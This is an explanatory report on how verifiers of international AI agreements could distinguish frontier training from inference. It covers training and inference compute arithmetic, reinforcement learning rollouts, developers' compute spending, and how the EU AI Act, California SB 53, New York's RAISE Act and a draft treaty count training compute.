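# Telling frontier AI training apart from inference and other permitted computing

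## What training and inference are, and why an agreement would treat them differently

Training sets the numbers inside an AI model, which are called its weights. Inference means running the model once those weights are fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both use the same specialized chips, often in the same buildings, and both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers.

Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of training runs and leave most inference unrestricted. No such agreement is in force. Such a cap can work only if an outsider can tell, with some confidence, which chips are training a model and which are doing work that the agreement permits. Whether an outsider can tell depends first on what the chips do in each case.

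### The training step

A language model is a chain of layers, each holding some of the weights. Text passes through the chain as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, the model predicts the next token at each point in a very large body of text, and software corrects the weights after every batch of predictions. One round of prediction and correction is a training step.

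A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text, often several million tokens, through the model's layers and produce a prediction for each position. Comparing the predictions with the actual text gives the loss, a single number that measures how wrong they were. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse order and calculate the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. A large run divides the batch among many copies of the model on different chips, so each copy has gradients only from its own share of the text. The copies therefore average their gradients over the network, which is called gradient synchronization. Finally, in the optimizer update, a rule called the optimizer converts the averaged gradients into a small correction to every weight, and all the copies start the next step with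 identical weights.

Training processes so many tokens at once that the chips can use each weight thousands of times after fetching it from memory, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. Memory has to hold the weights, the gradients, the optimizer's running averages and the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. A common training setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, not counting the intermediate results, while inference in the usual half-precision format takes 2 bytes per weight. Training also loads the network heavily, because at every step each copy of the model has to exchange a set of gradients roughly as large as the model itself.

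### The inference request

When a request arrives, the chips run the whole prompt through the layers in one forward pass, processing many tokens in parallel. At the level of the chip, this resembles the first half of a training step. The chips then generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it, and every token takes another pass through all the layers. To avoid repeating work, the chips store intermediate results for the text so far, and this store grows with the length of the conversation. Inference uses no backward pass or optimizer, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

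Generation is slow mainly because the chips must fetch every weight they use from memory for each token. When they serve a single user, they do only one multiplication and one addition with each weight. Nvidia's H100, the chip that much of this literature uses as its unit, can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time if it served one person. Companies reduce this idle time by generating for many users at once, so that the chips can use each fetched weight for all of them. Even then, memory speed often limits how fast the chips can generate tokens.

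Network traffic differs more sharply. A model too large for one chip must be spread over several, which exchange intermediate results at high speed in both training and inference. But a group of chips serving users only needs to receive prompts and send answers, at a few bytes per token, and has little need to exchange data with other groups serving the same model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference by putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, whose outside connection could carry text but not gradients.

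### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. The count follows from the steps above. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reckons one multiplication and one addition per token for each active weight in a forward pass. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since the chips compute gradients both for the weights and for the intermediate results that pass between layers. With N for the number of active weights (the papers call them parameters) and D for the number of training tokens:

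- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

Many recent models use only part of their weights for any one token, and for these models N counts only that "active" part.

Both formulas leave out a term that grows with the context, which is the amount of text the model processes at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the compute for a forward pass at 2N plus 2 × layers × context × width, where the width is how many numbers represent each token. For a model of ordinary proportions, the second term equals the first when the context is about 12 times the width, or 120,000 tokens at a width of 10,000. Contexts in 2020 were far shorter, so the term was safe to drop, but the simple estimate can be much too low for an agent that works through long documents. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of six for training and restores the context term.

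Pretraining a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat lower figure, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion half-precision operations per second. If the chips sustain half of that, the run takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 140,000 chip-days, which is 28 days on 5,000 chips. With 10 million tokens in a batch, there would be a million steps, one every 2.4 seconds, and the copies of the model would have to synchronize in each step.

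Frontier training runs, which produce the most capable general models, are much larger. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute (computing power) of that year's strongest systems at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months for a decade. If that pace held, a frontier run in 2026 would use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would occupy the same 5,000 chips for about two years, so developers use far more chips.

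If the example model answers a 1,000-token prompt with 500 tokens, it uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,500 = 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. On the same assumption, that takes one chip less than a second, though generation would be less efficient in practice. Twenty billion such requests would use as much compute as the training run. More generally, a model's inference uses as many FLOP as its pretraining did once it has processed three times as many tokens as its training data contained. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), a blog post from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, forecasts that serving billions of queries will dominate the demand for compute. A very large FLOP total is therefore not evidence of training by itself.

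### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the rest

Most other work in an AI company consists of training steps, inference, or both. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, uses ordinary training steps, but fewer of them. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used in its pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, which is inference, and is then trained using the scored attempts. Serving is inference for users, and synthetic data generation is inference whose output is used to train a model.

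The same forward pass could belong to several categories of computing depending on its purpose, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of their computing. In their hypothetical example, 19 percent goes to serving customers and 64 percent to research that makes models more capable. They count reinforcement-learning attempts, evaluations and the company's own coding agents as internal inference, and they separate out the customer inference that later feeds back into training.

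### Why permit inference

Some proposals cap training and spare inference on the view that developers and users know roughly what current models can do, whereas a larger training run might produce a system with abilities that nobody foresaw. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, wrote a full draft treaty on this basis. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let current applications continue. Groups of up to 16 H100s could stay outside monitored facilities; the example run above would take such a group 24 years. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that four name a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

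Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but no one can confidently predict those before training, so they limit computing operations instead. This is a rough substitute, and Scher and Thiergart claim only that the size of a pretraining run is sometimes a proxy for risk.

A limit on training, if it comes early enough, would also spare governments from having to control inference. Scher and colleagues argue that once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and by more invasive means.

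The remaining reasons are economic. *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, a July 2026 opinion column in Semafor, contends that current models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately, though it offers no estimate. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI is worthwhile, but they also hold that any intervention should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. The uses an agreement permits also affect whether the parties stay in it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers and finds that cooperation can be sustained only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the deal. On that reasoning, a treaty that also shut down chatbots and coding tools would leave both governments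 with less to gain and less reason to pay for inspectors.

Allowing inference during a pause carries a risk, because the chips that serve customers can also train models. In Gan's example, installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier sooner and sooner. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years, and cooperation can no longer be sustained after about 19 months. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, not a forecast, but the general trend depends less on the calibration as long as chips keep accumulating. Scher and colleagues address a related objection, that if a treaty leaves the chips in place, there is too little time to stop a country that breaks out of it. They accept that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild without existing chips and the industry that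 makes them. They still keep the hardware so that existing services can continue, and rely on verification and enforcement to manage the risk.

### The operator and the verifier

In such an agreement, the operator runs the chips and must show that it complies, and the verifier is an outside party that checks the operator without having to trust it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the operator the Prover and note that under some agreements each state would fill both roles, proving its own compliance while checking its peers. The operator may be a company, but Scher and Thiergart assume that any serious attempt to cheat would have a well-resourced government behind it.

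Even an honest operator has reasons to limit a verifier's access. Its data centers may hold valuable model weights, customers' data or military work, and a verifier with enough access to confirm compliance may also see some of these. Harack and colleagues regard this tradeoff between transparency and security as the main political obstacle to some agreements. Verification proposals concentrate on chips partly because of this tradeoff and partly because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Chips also come from few places, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

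Opinions differ on how soon verification will be possible. The Board's brief lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things outsiders could confirm today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about data-center computing cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Part of the difference comes from the setting, because a treaty on frontier training would be between rivals, and the brief adds that rivals without cooperative access and trust would first need hardware that is more secure against tampering.

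Anyone relying on such a treaty would first need to know whether a verifier can tell the kinds of work apart when the operator may be lying. Scher and colleagues begin their monitoring scheme with this task. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, because enforcing a deal on compute shares needs a workable line between inference, safety research and capability research, and both kinds of research may involve training.

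The distinction between training and inference may not always be the right basis for regulation. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged in 2024 that agreements might later have to cover inference, or the training that follows pretraining. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by using more compute at inference, as an early sign that progress might come to depend less on very large training runs. If it does, a verifier could correctly identify every large pretraining run and still miss the development that the treaty was meant to stop.

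## How reinforcement learning and heavy inference mix the two kinds of work

Since late 2024, AI companies have put much more computing into reinforcement learning and have run finished models for longer on each task to get better answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the shift away from pretraining. OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. Developers then began applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models. Much of the computing this requires is inference, even though it is part of a training run.

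### One reinforcement learning cycle

Suppose a developer is training a model to solve mathematics problems. Each training cycle starts when software copies the current weights, about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights, to a group of machines set up for inference. The machines then generate several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem in a batch. Developers use large batches so that enough of the rollouts succeed. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 rollouts per cycle as typical for a model with 32 billion weights.

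Next comes scoring. A program may compare the final answer with a known one, or a second model may read the rollout and grade it. In GRPO, a common method, the software then compares each score with those of the other rollouts for the same problem:

- Advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of ten rollouts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all ten fail or all ten succeed, the model has no difference to learn from, and the software can drop the group. Some developers select more strictly and train on only a small part of what the model generated.

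The training machines then run an ordinary training step on the selected rollouts, which makes the tokens in the better ones more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The new weights go back to the inference machines, which must generate fresh rollouts for the next cycle because the old ones came from weights that have since been replaced. Developers typically discard the old rollouts, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a record of what the model learned, which matters for any rule about synthetic data.

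Generating rollouts is computationally inference, and so is grading them with a second model. According to *NgramRL* (2026), production training systems run the generation stage on a dedicated inference engine, the kind of software that also serves users. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also describes the engines as the same, but distinguishes rollout generation from ordinary serving because the inference machines receive new weights after every update and the model is given the same problems again from cycle to cycle. An observer who saw only the arithmetic on one of these chips would see neither difference.

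The timing also differs from pretraining. In the pretraining example above, the copies of the model had to synchronize every 2.4 seconds. For a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, *SortedRL* (2026) reports that the generation stage alone takes 15 to 20 minutes per cycle. Developers can make even this pattern less distinct. Inference and training ran at the same time for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model trained on machines scattered around the world, so neither had to wait long for data from the other. In *RAPID* (2025), the model generates one large batch of rollouts, then goes through several updates before generating more.

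### The share of FLOP

The share of a reinforcement learning run's compute that goes to inference depends mostly on how many rollouts the developer generates for each one used in training. If a forward pass over a rollout takes one unit of compute, generating the rollout takes about one unit and training on it takes three, the same ratio as in the formulas above.

If a developer generates ten rollouts and trains on one, generation takes 10 units and training takes 3, so inference accounts for 77 percent of the total. If the developer trains on all ten, training takes 30 units and the inference share falls to 25 percent. If the developer generates g rollouts for each one it trains on, the inference share is g ÷ (g + 3), which is 50 percent at g = 3 and 97 percent at g = 100.

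Grading can raise these figures. If a judge model of the same size reads all ten rollouts, it adds 10 units of inference, and the shares become 87 percent and 40 percent.

*INTELLECT-2* reports an actual training-to-inference ratio of about 1:4, or 80 percent inference. If the ratio counts FLOP and leaves out grading, it corresponds to about 12 rollouts generated for each one trained on. The team expects inference's share to rise as tasks get harder, because the model will need more attempts to find a success. A pass-or-fail score also carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

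*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, says that forward passes can outnumber backward passes by 1,000 to 1 in reinforcement learning, compared with 1 to 1 in pretraining. This ratio counts passes, not FLOP. A model that writes a 1,000-token answer makes roughly 1,000 forward passes of one token each, while a single backward pass can cover the whole answer. That backward pass would then take more compute than the forward passes combined.

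### The share of chip-hours

Inference usually takes up a larger share of the run's time than of its FLOP. The survey collects earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long outputs, over 90 percent of each cycle. These come from synchronous systems, where the update starts only after the last required rollout finishes. *SortedRL* reports that generation takes up to 70 percent of the computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

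The difference arises because memory speed limits generation far more than it limits training. Denain and Wu (2026) allowed for this when they converted FLOP into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assumed that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, and the difference between these ranges suggests how uncertain the figure is.

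If the developer trains on all ten rollouts, with generation running at 5 percent of peak speed and training at 30 percent, generation takes 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 units of chip time and training takes 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100. Inference then makes up a quarter of the FLOP (10 of 40 units) but two thirds of the chip-hours. So a run measured as 70 percent inference by time could still be mostly training by arithmetic. If the developer trains on only one rollout in ten at the same speeds, inference's share of chip-hours rises to 95 percent.

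By contrast, a judge model that only reads can process a whole rollout in parallel, so grading may use as many FLOP as generation and still take a negligible part of the cycle, as *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* notes. The speed of generation also depends on batch size. *RAPID* reports that sampling takes much longer than the backward pass when batches are small, and it uses large batches to reduce that time.

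The choice of unit could change a verifier's result. If a treaty sets its threshold in FLOP but verifiers estimate compliance from chip-hours, they would need to know the efficiency of each stage, which the operator is best placed to misstate.

### How developers divide their compute

Public figures on how companies split their computing are incomplete, and most measure spending. The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is the least certain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Epoch AI had no direct figure for OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, and assumed that their later training took 1 to 30 percent as much compute as pretraining. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip industry, still described spending on reinforcement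 learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

The gains were already large relative to that spending. A later SemiAnalysis article reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's total research and development spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

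Some sources now claim that reinforcement learning uses more compute than pretraining, but the evidence is thin. The clearest case is Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from a marketing agency, relays Cursor's disclosure that reinforcement learning used more compute than pretraining the base model. The article extends this claim to frontier laboratories in general, but one company's model is not enough to establish it. Signal to Noise's newsletter *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week* (2026) puts post-training at 80 percent of frontier training compute, but that figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

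Pretraining has begun to improve again. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models, which is essentially their average error in predicting text held back from training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. However, the test set is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between models, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that pretraining's share will keep shrinking.

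More is known about final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, took total research spending at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the published models and compared the results with Epoch's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The other large disclosure is Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which Tom's Hardware analyzed in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the table, "R&D" covers all research and development compute, including the final runs.

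| Developer and period | Compute spending | Final training runs | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion on R&D, $1.8 billion on inference | 9.6% of R&D | 26% of the total |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million on R&D | 22.6% of R&D | Not estimated |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million on R&D | 12.3% of R&D | Not estimated |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion in all | Not disclosed | At most 44% of the total |
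| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion in all | Not disclosed | At most 27% of the total |

The OpenAI row is based on investor documents from September 2024, seen by journalists, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the true inference share was higher. Denain and Wu point out that their percentages would differ if they counted FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

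Even with those errors, the final run accounted for less than half of research spending at all three companies. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, models never released and other research. This work mixes training steps with inference, and no company in the table gives the proportions.

The 27 percent serving share leaves out some of Anthropic's inference because it covers only paying customers. Free access to its Claude models took at most another 7 percent, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Much of that internal use is also inference. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Rollouts would add to the inference those agents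 used.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a public measure. Soni reports from it that about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. That figure sorts compute by purpose, so a verifier could not use such an account to separate training from inference. The verifier could not tell them apart by building either, because Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

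The totals behind these shares are growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. With spending growing 4x per year, serving can grow several-fold in a year even while its share of the total falls.

### More capability from the same weights

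Inference-time compute is the computing used for a single task after training. The simplest way to use more of it is to have the model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps, checking them and trying other approaches before it answers. An operator can also generate many answers in parallel and pick one by majority vote or with a scoring program. Agents combine both methods. The model works in a loop where it uses tools such as a code editor, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes alongside many other copies of itself.

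The cost is easy to estimate for the example model with 100 billion active weights. A short request with 500 tokens of output took 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens, the cost rises to about 10¹⁶, and a thousand such attempts in parallel take 10¹⁹. That is still less than a six-hundred-thousandth of the model's pretraining compute, so one very expensive answer would not stand out in a data center's total. Large groups of agents are another matter. If 10,000 agents each processed 100 million tokens, they would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the pretraining run. (These sums leave out the context term, which would raise all the long-reasoning figures.)

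OpenAI published an early measurement of the gains from heavier inference when it announced o1 in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts used 64 times the computing and raised accuracy by nine percentage points, to 83 percent. Choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring model raised it to 93 percent. The weights of o1 were the same each time. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart from the same announcement that shows accuracy rising with both training compute and inference compute.

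The older GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the same problems. The jump from 12 to 74 percent came from both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Their effects are hard to separate because the training taught the model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. An agreement that froze all weights would leave today's reasoning models with that ability.

The benefit of parallel attempts depends on the model's chance of success and on whether anyone can recognize a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 2 percent, a hundred attempts give an 87 percent chance. At p = 0.01 percent, they give only a 1 percent chance, and if the model cannot solve the problem at all, more attempts add nothing. A correct answer also has little value if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones, so the method works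 best where answers are easy to check, as with software tests or formal proofs.

Recent results in mathematics suggest that heavy inference can solve problems well beyond school exams. Mowshowitz reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average budget of three hours per problem at the computing level of its "Pro" service. According to unverified posts collected by Latent Space, an AI news site, about 10,000 agents working together produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had not yet accepted that solution. The posts also say that the systems had about a year of reinforcement learning for working in groups, so inference alone would not explain the result.

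Businesses are moving toward heavier inference too. OpenAI's economists found in *The demand for frontier intelligence* that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. The study counts requests, not tokens, so it cannot show how much computing each request took. It does suggest that an agreement that exempted commercial inference would exempt a growing amount of long reasoning.

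Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mowshowitz disagree about how much of the recent progress is due to better base models, which affects whether a limit on pretraining would still hold back the most capable systems. Pachocki says that OpenAI had been posing open mathematics problems to its models for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began only with a base model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76. On his account, extra inference began to help once pretraining had passed a certain point. Mowshowitz accepts the sequence of events but not Pachocki's conclusion, because OpenAI was improving everything else over the same period. Giving an older model the same three hours on each problem would test the claim directly.

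## Defining a regulated training run by whether weights change

A reinforcement learning run may consist mostly of inference, but it ends with new weights. A rule could therefore define training by the result of the computing instead of the kind of arithmetic, and count any computing that changes weights as training.

Inference leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a rule based on weight changes distinguishes it from training, and the verifier doesn't have to guess the purpose of a forward pass. Changes to the weights can also be checked. A standard program can reduce a file of weights of any size to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes completely if even one weight changes. If the verifier trusts the machine that computes the hash, it can confirm that a set of chips is still running an approved model without seeing the weights. However, a matching hash shows only that this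 copy is unchanged. The operator may have trained another copy elsewhere, so the verifier still needs evidence about what the rest of the chips are doing.

The word "produces" also needs a definition. On a narrow reading, training includes only the steps that calculate and apply the update, while on a broad reading it also includes everything that feeds into the update, including rollouts and grading. If a run generates ten rollouts for each one it trains on and uses 10²³ FLOP for the training steps, it would use about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total, before any grading. The gap can be far wider. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about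 10¹¹, so the narrow reading would leave out more than 99 percent of the computing.

### What the laws and the draft treaty count

No law in force defines a regulated training run solely by whether weights change. The enacted laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report on their models or manage risks. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above a certain size.

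| Text | Threshold | How compute is added up | When a modified model becomes a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Compute used to train the model, with no rule for later phases | No rule |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative, including work meant to improve the model before deployment | When an outside company's changes use over a third of the original compute |
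| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | When it is "substantially modified", by criteria the developer publishes |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | No separate compute figure in its definition |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | Each run separately | Not needed, since further training of any existing model is post-training |

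President Biden's executive order, the first of these, required companies to report on models above the threshold, a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write more detailed conditions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the total covers activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. Whether compute counts therefore depends on its purpose and timing, and the total can include inference that doesn't change any weights.

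Erben and colleagues recommend a rule closer to the weight-change test. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because the model being trained generates them. Ordinary synthetic data meets neither condition, since other developers could reuse it for their own models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion does not fit well with Recital 111.

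Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model in law if its original developer keeps working on it. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If that company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models in the highest-risk class.

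California's SB 53 (2025) defines a model weight as a number "adjusted through training". Defining training as whatever changes the weights would therefore be circular, and the statute avoids this by naming the phases that count. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. The law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a published frontier model seems to have no duties under it.

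New York amended its law to reach nearly the same definition. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that it also covered smaller models made from frontier models by knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause. The wording published by the New York State Senate now has the same rule for adding up compute as California's.

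The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to the weight-change test. It defines a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", by gradients or another search or learning method. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and large-scale trials of training settings that update weights. The treaty's list of restricted frontier methods excludes methods that do not change a trained model's weights, such as prompting.

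The draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many are public. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could forbid large modifications. Under the draft, a verifier would count either the raw number of operations or the half-precision equivalent, whichever is higher, so an operator could not lower the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

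### Hard cases

A strict version of the test classifies any computing that changes a model's weights as training and everything else as inference. The table applies this version to eight kinds of work.

| Work | Do weights change? | Result of the strict test | Likely effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Only a small added set | Training, if the added set counts | Can be large on the trained task |
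| Merging models | Yes, with almost no computing | Training | Combines existing skills, usually with diminishing gains |
| Compression | Yes, throughout the file | Training | Usually a small loss |
| Distillation | In the smaller model only | Training of the smaller model | The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability |
| Learning during deployment | Yes, repeatedly | Training | Depends on how much the updates add up to |
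| External memory | No | Inference | Adds knowledge and working methods |
| Prompt optimization | Usually no | Inference | Makes better use of existing ability |
| Search with fixed weights | No | Inference | Can be large where answers are easy to check |

The strict test catches compression and merging work that poses little risk. Compressing a model typically means storing each weight with fewer bits to make inference cheaper. This changes the whole file and its hash, but the model learns nothing. The simplest kind of merging averages the weights of two models. For models with 100 billion weights, that takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, the same as generating one token. Under the draft treaty's wording, neither a plain average nor a change of number format would be a training run, because neither optimizes anything.

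A treaty would have to define "weights" carefully, because LoRA can train a model without changing its original weights. If one layer of the model is a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, LoRA might freeze the grid, train two strips of 10,000 by 16 numbers, and add their product to the grid. The strips contain 320,000 numbers in all, about 0.3 percent as many as the grid. The original file's hash stays the same, so a verifier who checked only that file would conclude that no training had taken place. The definition therefore has to cover any trained numbers that the model uses when it runs.

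LoRA trains only a small number of weights but still takes about two-thirds as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The chips have to pass gradients back through the frozen weights, so Erben and colleagues estimate that each one takes 4 FLOP per token, compared with 6 for a trained weight. Applying LoRA to the example model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 6 × 10²⁰ for ordinary fine-tuning.

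Prompt optimization can raise the same difficulty. Usually a program tries many written instructions and keeps the ones that score best, without training any numbers. A variant called prompt tuning uses gradients to adjust a block of numbers that the model processes before the user's text. The model's weights stay fixed, but the developer has run backward passes and saved the result. A definition covering all trained numbers would include this, but it could be missed if the definition is limited to numbers "in" the model.

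Distillation is training under every version of the test, because the smaller model's weights change. It is harder to decide how much compute to count. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold in California and New York, even if the larger model that produced the text took far more than 10²⁶ to train. Erben and colleagues would add the larger model's inference in some setups, but not its training compute, because they see no reliable way to work out how much of that compute carries over into the quality of the data. New York's original clause made this calculation unnecessary by counting only the compute cost of the distilled model itself, but that cost had to exceed $5 million, which would have excluded a model as small as the one in this example.

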